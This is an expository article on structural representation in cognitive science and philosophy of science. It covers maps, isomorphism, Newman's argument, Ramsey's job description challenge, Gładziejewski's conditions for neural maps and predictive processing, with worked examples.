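# Structural representation in cognitive science: maps, simulations and how a structure stands for its target

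## Vehicles, targets and structure-preserving mappings

A structural representation is something that stands for another thing by sharing its pattern of relations. The usual example is a map, whose dots lie on the paper in the same arrangement as the towns on the ground. Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the idea to explain how a brain or an artificial neural network could contain something that stands for the world outside it. Martínez (2025) writes in *Mental Representation* that researchers often try to explain how a human, an animal or a machine manages a task by supposing that items inside it stand for other items, many of them outside.

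Sharing a pattern with something is only one way of standing for it. *Representation Reconsidered* (Ramsey, 2007) draws on the American philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between icons, indices and symbols. Icons resemble their objects, indices have a causal or lawlike tie to them, as tree rings have to a tree's age, and symbols, such as words, mean what they do by convention. The idea of structural representation developed from Peirce's idea of an icon. But nothing in a brain looks like a town, so it is hard to say what the resemblance consists in.

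### A map of three towns

Suppose a sheet of paper has three dots on it, which stand for the towns of Aldby, Borrow and Carden. The sheet is the **vehicle**, the physical item that does the representing. In a brain, the vehicle might be a firing pattern. The area containing the three towns is the **target**, the thing the vehicle stands in for on an occasion of use. The **content** is what the vehicle represents, or how it represents its target as being. Here, the content is that the towns lie at particular distances from one another.

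| Dots | Gap on the paper | Towns | Distance on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 cm | Aldby and Borrow | 20 km |
| 1 and 3 | 3 cm | Aldby and Carden | 30 km |
| 2 and 3 | 4 cm | Borrow and Carden | 40 km |

Let f be the function that takes each dot to its town, so that f(dot 1) is Aldby. Let V be some relation among the dots and H some relation among the towns. There is a **structural correspondence** between the sheet and the country if, whichever dots a and b we pick,

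V(a, b) holds if and only if H(f(a), f(b)) holds.

In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga gives the formula in this two-way form and credits it to the philosopher Nicholas Shea. For example, let V be "less than 2.5 cm apart" and H "less than 25 km apart". Dots 1 and 2 satisfy V, and their towns satisfy H. The other two pairs of dots fail V, and their towns fail H, so the formula holds for every pair. It would also hold with 3.5 cm and 35 km, or with any other cut-off at the same scale, which is why a driver can read distances off the map with a ruler.

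Now suppose a printing error puts dot 3 only 2 cm from dot 1. Those dots now satisfy V, but Aldby and Carden are still 30 km apart and do not satisfy H, so the correspondence fails for that pair. The target has not changed, because the driver is still using the sheet to get around the same three towns. But the content has changed, because the sheet now represents Aldby and Carden as 20 km apart. A map can be wrong because its content can fail to match its target.

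A land map can mislead as an example because its distances stand for distances, whereas the relation in the vehicle and the relation in the target need not be of the same kind. The philosopher Facchin makes this point in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* with a sea chart on which darker colour stands for deeper water. Suppose the chart has three patches with 20, 50 and 80 per cent ink, standing for water 10, 40 and 200 metres deep. Let V be "darker than" and H be "deeper than". Whenever one patch is darker than another, the water it stands for is also deeper, and if the order of the pair is reversed, neither relation holds. The formula therefore holds throughout, although V compares shades of ink and H compares depths of water.

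The chart preserves less than the land map does, however. The steps in ink are equal, at 30 percentage points each, but the steps in depth are 30 metres and then 160. A sailor without a key can tell which patch marks deeper water but not how much deeper it is. Two things can therefore correspond under one relation but not another, so calling a vehicle "structurally similar" to its target makes little sense without saying which relations match.

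Brains seem to contain both sorts of case. In area V1, an early stage of vision in the cortex, neurons near one another represent neighbouring areas of the visual field. Nearness here stands for nearness, and Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, compares this to an ordinary map. In rate coding, a neuron fires faster as a stimulus grows more intense. This is more like the sea chart, because "faster than" among firing rates corresponds to "more intense than" among stimuli.

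### How close a match

The mapping between the dots and the towns is an **isomorphism**. It pairs each dot with exactly one town and each town with exactly one dot, and the relation holds among the dots if and only if the corresponding relation holds among the towns. Few real vehicles match their targets this neatly. A **homomorphism** also preserves relations, but it can map several elements to the same one.

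A thermometer example from Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* shows why the looser notion is useful. The thermometer covers temperatures from 0 to 100 °C, and its column of liquid rises from 0 to 100 cm in steps of 1 cm, giving 101 possible heights. If temperature varies continuously, there are infinitely many temperatures, so heights and temperatures cannot be paired one to one. Instead, each height covers a band of temperatures. The column might stand at 20 cm at both 20.2 °C and 20.7 °C, for example. Maley therefore runs the function from target to vehicle, the opposite direction from Artiga, and requires only that the height never fall as the temperature rises. A taller column then always means a higher temperature, but because the instrument's resolution is limited, the temperature can rise without the column getting taller.

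A **partial mapping** leaves some elements out. The sheet with three dots has no dots for the farms between the towns, and a coffee stain on it does not correspond to any lake. Facchin's definition allows this because it requires a one-to-one pairing among at least some of the elements on each side. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, go further and treat similarity as a matter of degree. They observe that mapmakers deliberately simplify and even distort, and they expect something similar of representations in the brain, because a vehicle that copied its target in full detail would take too many resources to build and run.

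Authors also differ over whether the match must run in both directions. In Facchin's description of maps, if two parts of the vehicle stand in a relation, then the corresponding parts of the target stand in the corresponding relation. Artiga's formula adds the converse. This difference affects what a blank space means. Suppose a line joins dots 1 and 2, no line joins dots 1 and 3, and roads connect Aldby to both other towns. The map meets Facchin's condition because its one line corresponds to a real road, but it fails Artiga's because it omits a road. Someone who assumed that the match ran in both directions would wrongly conclude that no road leads from Aldby to Carden.

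None of these definitions is yet a definition of representation. With a free choice of relations, one can find a correspondence between almost any two collections of things. Most accounts therefore add that some system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that the correspondence helps to explain the system's success at a task.

### Detectors and the job of a representation

A **detector**, or indicator, is a state that stands for something because it reliably occurs when that thing is present. The thermometer is also a detector, specifically a graded one, with a range of states whose order follows the order of the temperatures. Facchin's example of an all-or-nothing detector is a garage door's infrared motion sensor, which has two states and switches on when a car pulls up. The "on" state has no parts corresponding to the car's wheels or windscreen, and is connected to the car only by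 a chain of causes.

The **status question**, as Facchin calls it, is why a state counts as a representation at all. For example, does the "on" state represent anything, or is it just a switch in the door's circuit? If it is a representation, it might represent a car, any large moving object, or merely a change in the infrared light that reaches the sensor. The **content question** is why a representation stands for one of these and not another. In Facchin's view, the status question logically comes first, since a state must be a representation before it can have any particular content. But the facts that answer one question may be quite different from those that answer the other.

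The status question owes much of its current prominence to Ramsey, who complained that philosophers had focused on content and neglected what a representation is supposed to do. Ramsey's **job description challenge** requires anyone who posits inner representations to explain how a physical state actually serves as one in the system that contains it. In an analogy from *Representation Reconsidered*, a theorist claims that some organic process involves a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says only that it soaks up a chemical. This describes a sponge, so the theory contains no pump, even if the structure is real and the chemistry is right.

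Ramsey uses a compass to distinguish a representation's job from its content. The needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north. It serves as a representation because a traveller consults it to learn which way to go. Someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. The example is limited because a compass needs a traveller to read it, and there is no traveller inside the brain. A little reader in the brain would need beliefs and goals of its own, so the explanation would have to start again with that reader. Ramsey takes this worry from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

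An acceptable job description therefore must not tacitly assume an intelligent interpreter, and it must not be so lax that almost anything counts as a representation. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, illustrates the second problem with the immune system, which responds reliably to infections, although nobody would say that its function is to represent them. Ramsey concludes that responding reliably to something is not enough to represent it, and that the states many neuroscientists call representations are often only relays.

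Ramsey tests each candidate against our ordinary understanding of representation, but Ward notes that the philosopher Robert Rupert denies that a scientific posit has to fit the ordinary notion. Ramsey defends the test by imagining a "representational theory of disease" whose representations turn out to be viruses and bacteria doing what they normally do. Calling them representations would add nothing to the theory. This seems right, but it shows only that a label cannot explain anything by itself, not how much of the everyday idea a science has to keep. Ramsey concedes that the test is partly a judgment call.

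Structural correspondence looks like a promising way to meet the challenge, and Ramsey thinks a purely mechanical system can contain things that represent in the way icons do. Artiga reconstructs the wider reasoning in order to dispute it. On this reasoning, maps are representations if anything is, and people use them successfully by exploiting a correspondence between map and terrain. If a mechanism in the brain succeeds at its task by exploiting the same sort of correspondence, there is about as much reason to call it a representation as there is to call the map one. Maps also seem to work quite differently from motion sensors, so accepting this conclusion would not require treating the sensor in every garage door as a representation.

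### States as points in a space

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, and at any moment each unit has an activation, which is a number. The activations of a layer with two units can be plotted as a point on a flat graph. Suppose a picture of a lion puts the layer at (0.7, 0.7), a tiger puts it at (0.8, 0.6) and a lorry at (0.1, 0.2). The lion's point is then about 0.14 from the tiger's and about 0.78 from the lorry's. A layer with three units needs a three-dimensional space, and one with a thousand units needs a thousand dimensions, but distances work the same way. This space of possible states, with one dimension for each unit, is the layer's **activation space**. The list of numbers that locates a point in it is an activation vector, which can serve as a vehicle just as a sheet of paper can. The resemblance between the lion and the tiger lies in the distance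 between their points, not in either point alone.

Facchin finds that the literature uses "structural representation" for four different things. A structural map is a single vehicle whose inner layout mirrors the layout of its target, like the sheet with the three dots. A structural simulation is a computing process whose state changes mirror changes or relations in its target, as when a shop's computer subtracts each sale from the recorded stock while the goods leave the shelves. A structural space is a set of possible states whose ordering or distances mirror those of the things they stand for, as the heights of the thermometer's column mirror temperatures. Structural dynamics is a sequence of states whose timing mirrors the timing of events in the target, as when the garage sensor goes on and off while cars come and go.

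## Accounts of structural representation in the philosophy of science

Much of the theory of structural representation comes from philosophers who studied scientific models rather than brains. A scientific model is also a vehicle, which scientists study to learn about a target they cannot easily experiment on, such as an ocean liner or an economy. Philosophers wanted to know what makes something a model of one particular target, and a natural first answer was that it shares the target's structure.

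### Reasoning with a stand-in

In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer argued that several seemingly unrelated kinds of representation, including some mental ones, depend on a structure shared by the vehicle and its target. This structure lets someone reason about the vehicle and reach conclusions about the target. Swoyer called this **surrogative reasoning**. Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, illustrates it with a passenger who plans a journey using a map of the London Underground. The passenger looks only at coloured lines on glossy paper, but learns which trains to catch.

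The reasoning has three steps, which measurement can illustrate. Suppose a carpenter wants to know, without lifting them, whether two planks laid end to end will cross a gap. The carpenter first encodes the situation in numbers by measuring the planks, at 1.7 and 2.6 metres, and the gap, at 4.1 metres. The second step uses only the numbers: 1.7 + 2.6 = 4.3, which is greater than 4.1. Finally, the carpenter translates the result back into a claim about the planks, which is that they will cross the gap with 20 centimetres to spare.

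This works because of two facts about length. Write f(a) for the length of a in metres, and a∘b for the object that results from putting a and b end to end. Then:

f(a∘b) = f(a) + f(b)

a is longer than b if and only if f(a) > f(b).

The first line means that adding numbers mirrors joining planks. *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac 2019) explains that algebraists define isomorphism with an equation of the same form, with any operation on either side. The second line lets the carpenter infer from "4.3 is greater than 4.1" that the planks are longer than the gap. Swoyer required only a looser mapping, the Δ/Ψ-morphism, which has to preserve one set of relations from target to vehicle and a possibly different set from vehicle to target.

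Only some mathematical conclusions also hold for the physical things that the numbers represent. The number 2 is prime, but a two-metre plank is not prime in any sense, and its length in centimetres is 200, which is not a prime number. The mathematical operation also has to match the physical process. A litre of water and a litre of alcohol make slightly less than two litres of mixture, so adding the volumes overestimates the total even when the arithmetic is correct.

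Translating a fact about a model into a claim about its target can take a good deal of theory. Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation*, describe a shipbuilder choosing a new engine for the liner SS *Monterey*. The builder tows a scale model through a tank and measures the water's resistance. If the model is a hundredth of the liner's length, it has a ten-thousandth of the surface area and a millionth of the volume, so multiplying the measured resistance by 100 would be a mistake. The builder needs fluid mechanics to work out the ship's resistance from the model's.

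### Why resemblance is not enough

The simplest theory of how models represent is that a vehicle represents a target if and only if the two are similar. The structural version replaces similarity with isomorphism. Few people have defended this version outright, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), and critics have partly had to reconstruct it. Still, its failures show what a better theory would have to add. Suárez (2003) collected the main arguments against the structural version, one of which goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1968 work on pictures.

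Goodman argued that resemblance has the wrong logical properties. An engineer's drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge in Scotland represents the bridge, but the bridge does not represent the drawing. Isomorphism, however, is symmetric: if a function maps the drawing onto the bridge and preserves the relations, its inverse does the same from the bridge to the drawing. Isomorphism is also reflexive, because pairing each beam with itself preserves every relation among the beams. On the simple theory, then, the bridge represents both the drawing and itself. Isomorphism is also transitive, but representation need not be. The bridge can serve as an emblem of Edinburgh, but, as Suárez observes in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, the engineer's drawing does not thereby represent the city.

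Requiring only a homomorphism helps a little. There can be a homomorphism from temperatures to thermometer heights without one in the other direction, so the relation need not be symmetric. But the mapping that takes each element of a structure to itself is also a homomorphism, so the relation is still reflexive.

Resemblance can also occur without representation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Because the ant has never seen Churchill and is not trying to draw anyone, Putnam concluded that the trail is not a picture of him. Isomorphism is not enough for representation either. Mathematicians such as Riemann studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein used them to describe spacetime. If isomorphism were enough, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Riemann would have discovered general relativity.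 The same mathematics can also describe a pendulum and an electric circuit, so a structure that matches both cannot by itself determine which of them a model is about.

Then there are models that are wrong. Nguyen and Frigg imagine a film stunt in which a car jumps between the raised halves of London's Tower Bridge. The planner treats the car as a sphere that flies from one sloping plane to another in a vacuum. Newtonian mechanics then gives the lowest safe speed:

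v = √[ g l (1 − cos α) / sin 2α ]

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the bridge and α is the angle of each half. If l is 60 metres and α is 30 degrees, the car needs about 9.5 metres per second, or 34 kilometres per hour. But suppose the planner misread the angle, which is really 60 degrees. The car then needs about 18.4 metres per second, or 66 kilometres per hour, and a driver who trusts the model will fall into the Thames. The model was inaccurate, but it still represented the bridge. The simple theory is incompatible with this, because it requires a match for representation.

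Contessa uses a distinction from logic to separate representation from faithful representation. A surrogative inference is valid if the standard way of interpreting the vehicle permits it, and sound if its conclusion is also true of the target. Someone with a 1930s Underground map can validly infer that no direct train runs from Euston to Oxford Circus. The inference is unsound today because the Victoria line now connects them. The old map still represents the present network, but is only partly faithful to it.

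Some defenders of structural accounts reply by appealing to partial isomorphisms. These accommodate omissions, but it is less clear that they accommodate distortions, such as treating a car as a sphere.

These arguments show that resemblance is not sufficient for representation, but they are much weaker against the claim that it is one ingredient. Goodman's worry about that second claim was that any two things are similar in some respect, so requiring similarity without specifying the respect excludes nothing. A defender can require similarity in the relevant respects, but then has to say which respects those are, and it would be circular to answer "the ones in which the model represents the target".

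### Newman's argument

Goodman's worry has an exact counterpart for structure, which the mathematician Max Newman published in 1928. He was objecting to Bertrand Russell's argument in *The Analysis of Matter* that we can know only the structure of the external world.

The argument depends on the logician's definition of a relation as a set of ordered pairs. "Taller than", for example, is the set of all pairs whose first member is taller than the second. Any other set of pairs is also a relation, whether or not anyone has a word for it.

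Let A and B be two sets of the same size, and let R be any relation on A. Because the sets are the same size, some function f pairs each member of A with exactly one member of B and leaves nothing over. Now define a relation S on B by this rule:

S(f(x), f(y)) holds if and only if R(x, y) holds.

Every member of B is the partner of exactly one member of A, so the rule gives exactly one answer for every pair in B. S therefore exists, and f preserves R by the definition of S, so f is an isomorphism. The same construction works for relations with three or more places, and for any number of relations at once.

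Among three children, Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cal. "Taller than" is then the set of pairs (Ann, Ben), (Ann, Cal) and (Ben, Cal). We can pair Ann with a teapot, Ben with a spoon and Cal with a candle, and define S as the set of pairs (teapot, spoon), (teapot, candle) and (spoon, candle). One child is taller than another exactly when S holds between the objects paired with them. Nothing about the objects themselves made this true, and the candle may well be the tallest of them. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, and each pair can be in a relation or out of it, so there are 2⁹, or 512, possible relations. By the same method, the sheet with three dots maps the teapot, spoon and candle as perfectly as it maps Aldby, Borrow and Carden.

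The result was very damaging for Russell, because if we know only that some relations in the world have a certain structure, then all we know, apart from what logic tells us, is how many things there are. Putnam made a similar argument about computers in 1988. He argued that we can divide the continuous behaviour of any physical system, such as a stone, into successive states and label them to match the states of a chosen computing machine. The stone then counts as "implementing" the machine. If computation required only a matching structure, we would learn almost nothing from the claim that a brain carries out a particular computation.

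But the argument works only if we can choose S freely. Suppose distance is the only relation allowed, on the sheet and on the table. Then the sheet matches the teapot, spoon and candle, at some scale, only if the distances between these objects are in the ratio 2:3:4. Isaac gives a purely mathematical example. One can pair the whole numbers with the fractions so that none are left over, but no pairing preserves the order "less than", because between any two fractions there is another, while no whole number lies between 2 and 3. Someone could invent a new ordering of the fractions that a pairing does preserve, but the question was about "less than".

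### Which relations count

The most direct reply to Newman is to admit only some relations. The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam this way in 1984, holding that some relations are "natural" and others are arbitrary collections of pairs. Russell had replied similarly in a letter to Newman, suggesting that we perceive at least one relation directly and so know more about it than its structure. As Isaac notes, this concedes Newman's point, because it gives up the claim that we know only structure. That was a serious concession for Russell, but a theory of maps doesn't need the claim, since we already know what distance is.

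Restricting the relations to natural or physical ones still leaves a target with more than one structure. Suárez's later survey, also called *Scientific Representation*, shows this with the Forth Rail Bridge. One can take the bridge's beams as the elements and describe which beams cross, or take its joints as the elements and describe how many beams meet at each. There are more joints than beams, so the two structures are not isomorphic, yet both are physically real. The restriction therefore doesn't determine which structure a drawing of the bridge has to match.

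The person using a model can settle what it represents. Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, proposed that scientists use a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, and specify which similarities they intend. Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, holds that nothing represents anything unless someone uses, makes or takes it to do so. Appealing to a user answers most of the earlier objections. The engineer uses the drawing to represent the bridge and not the other way round, and the ant has no purpose. The stunt planner's hypothesis about the angle can be false and still be about Tower Bridge.

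A drawback of Giere's account is that similarity no longer makes anything a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the agent's intentions make something a representation in this account, while similarity becomes either one style of representing among others or a standard of accuracy. Toon (2012) agrees that appealing to scientists is a promising way to defend similarity, but objects that Giere's version does not capture what they do with a model.

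Structure still matters, however. Suárez imagines stipulating that a sheet of paper stands for the sea and two pens for ships. The pens can cross paths and collide, so the arrangement shows that ships can too. One could instead stipulate that the paper stands for the ships and the pens for the sea, but moving the pens would then reveal nothing about collisions. The user decides what the paper and pens stand for, but the structure of these objects limits what anyone can learn from them. *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation* (Chakravartty 2010) distinguishes views that emphasise objective relations, such as isomorphism, from views that emphasise what users do, and calls the conflict between them "apparent". Suárez's example suggests that the conflict is only apparent because the two kinds of view answer different questions.

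Isaac also argues that Newman's objection conflates two levels of claim. At the mathematical level, isomorphism holds between mathematical structures, and Newman's proof is correct. But northern California and a paper map of it are not mathematical structures. To call them isomorphic is to make a looser, conceptual claim that each has its own elements and relations, that the relations on the map mirror those on the ground, and that there is some reason to expect them to, such as a process that produced the match. We can build mathematical models of the map and the region and prove that the models are isomorphic. But if we made up the relations in the second model to fit the first, we learn nothing about California from the proof.

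Isaac's best case comes from the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began recording from cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They knew that the eye and its wiring project the visual scene onto area V1, so they had reason to expect a structural correspondence, but they did not know which features of the scene the cells corresponded to. They tried spots of light, dark spots and assorted images without success. Then a slide went too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's view, and a cell fired. The features turned out to be moving edges with particular orientations. Unlike Newman, who could define S however he liked, Hubel and Wiesel had to find a feature among those that reached the cell through the eye.

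Sometimes the mechanism is unknown. In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two pictures showed the same solid object from different angles. The time people took increased linearly with the angle between the two views. Isaac takes this as evidence of a correspondence between rotation in space and a mental process, although the experiment did not reveal the elements of that process.

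Isaac counts only the relations that investigators have already accepted as candidates, given their methods and what they know of the system. This is a good answer to the charge that isomorphism claims are empty, but a weaker account of what makes something a representation. It helps a scientist decide which correspondences to take seriously without showing whether the cat's brain uses them. Mud with a footprint in it does not represent the foot, even though the print and the foot correspond through a mechanism that everyone understands.

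### Models without a reader

A tracker can turn the footprint into a representation by reading it. A theory of mental representation cannot appeal to such a reader, because a reader in the brain would itself need explaining. Contessa states that a vehicle represents its target only for someone. The philosophers Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen go further and argue that every other kind of representation derives from mental representation. In their example, a salt shaker represents Madagascar as soon as a diner stipulates that it does. Critics object that the stipulation does not explain how anyone could learn about Madagascar from a salt shaker. But if models depend even partly on minds to represent their targets, an account of mental representation that relies on users is circular.

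Suárez argued against attempts to "naturalise" representation, that is, to explain it without mentioning anyone's purposes, and thought that only theories that abandoned this aim were likely to succeed. Philosophers of science can accept this conclusion because scientists have purposes, but cognitive scientists cannot accept it if they want representations in the head to help explain how an animal comes to have purposes.

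Morgan (2013) reports in *Representations gone mental* that many philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain mental representation through isomorphism or some other abstract resemblance. Swoyer's three steps apply fairly easily to an animal in a maze: its senses encode facts about the maze, processes in its brain operate on the resulting states, and the results are translated back into a left turn instead of a sentence. The objections apply too. If a firing pattern shares the maze's layout, then the maze also shares the pattern's layout, and so might a second maze that the animal has never entered. If the animal has the layout wrong, the pattern may not exactly match either maze.

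In *Neural representations*, Astobiza argues that Suárez's account fails to capture representations in the brain, and appeals instead to the roles neural states play and the direction in which the brain processes signals. The direction of processing breaks the symmetry without a user, since signals run from the maze to the brain and then to the muscles. But direction is not enough, because signals also run from a car to a garage sensor and then to the door, and the sensor does not structurally represent the car. Many cognitive scientists therefore replace the user with exploitation. This would also exclude Newman's invented relations, because they make no difference to what the system does.

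## Structural maps, in which one vehicle mirrors one target

A driver uses a road map by reading it, but maps in the brain have to work without a reader. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, tries to show how a purely mechanical part could do a road map's job. To answer Ramsey's job description challenge, he lists four conditions that make a map work as a representation and then looks for a part of the brain that meets them. These conditions have become the standard account of maps and models in the brain.

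### Four conditions on a road map

Suppose a driver in Aldby uses the sheet with three dots, now with roads drawn on it, to reach Carden. For the sheet to represent the country, its structure has to match the country's at least partly, and the driver's success has to depend on that match. This dependence answers Goodman's objection that resemblance is symmetric, because only the sheet has a function that it would perform badly if the match failed.

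A map's job is to guide action. A driver turns left because of how the lines run on the paper, and arrives because the roads run the same way. For an example without a driver, Gładziejewski uses a toy car that Ramsey took from the philosopher Robert Cummins. The car has to get through an S-shaped track. Inside the car is a groove of the same shape, and as the car moves forward, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the steering wheel. The groove is the representational vehicle and the track is the target. Gładziejewski calls the steering wheel the consumer, the part that uses the vehicle. It understands nothing, but it steers the car correctly only if the groove matches the track.

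Gładziejewski and Miłkowski turn this dependence into a causal test. Someone recuts the groove, or bends the track and leaves the groove alone, then checks whether the car crashes more often. If changing the resemblance changes success, then the resemblance is one of the causes of success. They expect closer resemblance to help only up to a point. For example, a statistical model that fits every chance variation in past data predicts new data worse than a simpler one.

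The vehicle must also work when its target is absent. The driver could plan the trip from another continent. A satellite navigation system shows a weaker kind of independence, because the driver is already on the road but prepares for a turning not yet in view. Only this weak kind is required. Gładziejewski defines it for mechanisms as the ability of the vehicle and its consumer to do their work with no causal connection to the target, even if the system as a whole has one. The toy car meets this condition, since its wheels touch the track but its groove and steering wheel do not interact with the track. Strong independence would require cutting off the whole car, as when a more elaborate car tries out several grooves on a miniature track before setting off.

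Finally, the user must be able to detect error. The driver cannot compare the map with the ground from above, but can notice arriving in the wrong town. Either the map is wrong, or it is right and the driver started from a different dot than intended, and the driver cannot tell which from the failure alone. A car could detect error by counting its bumps against the walls and stopping after a certain number, or by comparing its sensor readings with those from a trial run on the miniature track.

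A door key shows why Gładziejewski wants all four conditions. Its shape has to match the lock, and opening the door depends on the match, yet nobody thinks that a key represents a lock. Error detection does little to exclude the key, because someone whose key will not turn soon learns that it is the wrong one. The key fails the condition of use in the target's absence, since it does nothing until it is in the lock. Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that in anything as complex as a brain, error detection follows from guidance by resemblance anyway, since failures then indicate a poor match. The account therefore relies largely on use in the target's absence to exclude cases like the key.

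Gładziejewski offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient, not as a definition, so something could be a representation without meeting them all. The conditions mainly address whether something is a representation at all, and Facchin notes that some philosophers who accept them add a separate theory of content. Other philosophers argue that even detectors can meet all four.

The resemblance has to hold between the parts of one vehicle and the parts of one target. All three dots are on the sheet at once, and dot 1 stands for Aldby because of its place among the others. A thermometer's column has only one height at a time, so its possible heights are not parts of a single object the way the dots are parts of the sheet.

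### A map in the visual cortex

V1 looks like a structural map. When an animal views a pattern on a screen, the activity in its V1 forms a stretched version of that pattern. The centre of gaze takes up far more cortex than the edges of vision, so two shapes that are close together on the screen can be fairly far apart in the brain. The layout therefore preserves which areas are neighbours better than it preserves distances, which the resemblance condition allows.

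Some of this activity occurs even without direct input. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, describe recordings from capuchin monkeys in the part of V1 that corresponds to the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no light receptors. The cells there continued the orderly layout of the rest of V1. They did not respond to stimuli that fell wholly inside the blind spot, but they did respond to larger ones, apparently because the brain fills the gap using cues from its edges. This activity is only modestly independent of input, since the surrounding scene still drives the cells.

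Guidance is a bigger problem. If the cells of V1 were jumbled and their connections stretched so that each cell kept the same inputs and outputs, the animal should see and act as before, apart from delays in the longer fibres. Facchin uses a similar thought experiment against the maps of the body elsewhere in the cortex, and extends the conclusion to cortical maps in general. Their layout may exist because short connections save energy and time, although some researchers have found only a weak link between layout and wiring length. An electrician might likewise put the fuses for neighbouring rooms side by side to save cable. The fuse box would then mirror the floor plan, but the lights would work just as well with the fuses in a different order.

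Both sides cite an experiment that Hartmann and colleagues published in 2016. They gave rats infrared sensors facing in different directions and wired the sensors to the touch area of the cortex, where the layout of the cells follows the layout of the body. In some rats the wiring matched this layout, so the forward-facing sensor fed the area for the head, and in others it did not. Facchin reports that all the rats eventually became good at telling infrared lights apart, though those with the matching wiring learned faster. Thomson and Piccinini instead cite the finding that scrambling the connections disorients a rat that has already learned to use the sensors.

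Both findings can be true, and neither settles the matter. As Facchin acknowledges, rewiring a sensor changes both which cells receive its signals and where in the cortex those signals arrive. The rats' disorientation shows that behaviour depends on which cells carry signals from which direction, but not that it depends on where those cells lie.

### Predictive processing

Gładziejewski's main candidate for a map in the brain does not need a layout of this kind. It comes from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its errors. According to the theory, the brain contains a **generative model**, which produces mock sensory signals from hypotheses about what is causing the real ones. In *Predictive coding and representationalism*, Gładziejewski (2015) argues that this model is a sort of map of causes and probabilities.

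Suppose an animal sees black stripes on an orange background, which could belong to a tiger or to a plush toy. In its surroundings, 80 per cent of such things are tigers and 20 per cent are toys. A tiger growls in half of all encounters, and a toy, which may have a sound chip, in 5 per cent. If the animal now hears a growl, Bayes's theorem gives the probability that it has met a tiger:

P(tiger | growl) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 0.98

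A good generative model resembles the animal's world in three respects. Its prior probabilities match how common tigers and toys are, and its likelihoods match how often each growls. Its hidden variables, which stand for causes such as tigers, influence one another over time as those causes do.

The model guides action, because an animal that mistakes a tiger for a toy and tries to hug it will receive signals very unlike the ones it predicted. The model works ahead of its input, as satellite navigation does. Gładziejewski thinks it may also run without input, in imagery and dreams, but treats this as unsettled. Prediction error has the same role as the bumps against the wall. The brain can respond to it by choosing another hypothesis, which is like finding a new position on the same map, or by adjusting the model's parameters, which is like redrawing the map.

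Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, build on this argument to defend a representational reading of the theory and to say what generative models represent. Facchin rejects that reading. *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism* (2021) reconstructs the usual reasoning for it: perception is a kind of inference, inference requires representations, and generative models, being models, represent things by mirroring their structure. Facchin's doctoral dissertation from the same year, *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, disputes Gładziejewski's case for treating generative models as structural representations and develops a non-representational account.

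The weak point in that case is the vehicle. Gładziejewski compares the world with a statistical network, and leaves it to neuroscience to discover how nervous tissue encodes the likelihoods, priors and changes over time. But the resemblance condition applies to a physical thing and its parts. Equations might describe a brain's behaviour very well, and mirror the causes of its input, even if no piece of tissue had parts that paired off with those causes. The connections between neurons are obvious candidates for these parts, since learning changes them. Facchin replies that each connection helps to store many contents and each content is spread over many connections, so connections and contents do not pair off one to one. If this is right, predictive processing could be true even if the brain contains no structural map.

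### Whether anyone has observed a neural representation

Thomson and Piccinini think that neural representations were once only theoretical but have now been observed, and that neuroscientists routinely record and manipulate them. They compare this to the nineteenth-century dispute over whether nerve fibres formed a continuous network or belonged to separate cells, which better stains and microscopes eventually settled. They count a signal as a sensory representation if it carries information about something outside the system, belongs to a range of similar signals that map onto a range of similar external states, and helps to guide behaviour.

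Some of Thomson and Piccinini's best evidence comes from area MT, a region of the monkey's visual cortex where almost every neuron responds most strongly to motion in a particular direction. When experimenters stimulated a site tuned to one direction, the monkeys' reports of motion shifted towards that direction. When they shut the area down with chemicals, the monkeys became much worse at judging motion but did as well as before on other visual tasks. The activity therefore contributes to behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. Thomson and Piccinini also describe cells in the prefrontal cortex that stay active for seconds after a cue vanishes, while a monkey waits to look towards where the cue appeared.

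This is strong evidence that the signals meet Thomson and Piccinini's criteria, but those criteria are looser than Gładziejewski's. They require a range of signals that matches a range of states, which a thermometer has, but they do not require a single vehicle with parts.

Facchin finds no single vehicle that mirrors a target. The response of one neuron has no obvious parts to match with parts of a stimulus; no one supposes, for example, that the first spike in a burst stands for the left end of a bar. A brain region's possible responses may together mirror a set of stimuli, but they cannot be parts of one vehicle because the region gives only one response at a time. The cells of a cortical map do exist at the same time, but each responds to many things. Cells in MT, for instance, are sensitive to the speed, size, position and depth of a stimulus as well as to its direction.

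Defenders can reply that a map may be partial and distorted. Facchin accepts this only for local faults. A map could use one dot for both Paris and Rome, but not if nearly all its dots stood for more than one city. Facchin's answer is less decisive than it looks, because responding to several features is different from standing for several places. A red dot on a road map may show both where a town is and that it is large, and it still stands for one town. A V1 cell that responds to both position and orientation could likewise have a single place in a map of positions. Facchin has a better case in the motor cortex. As a young animal develops, more sites there represent more than one limb, so the match with the body seems to get worse even as the animal's control of movement improves.

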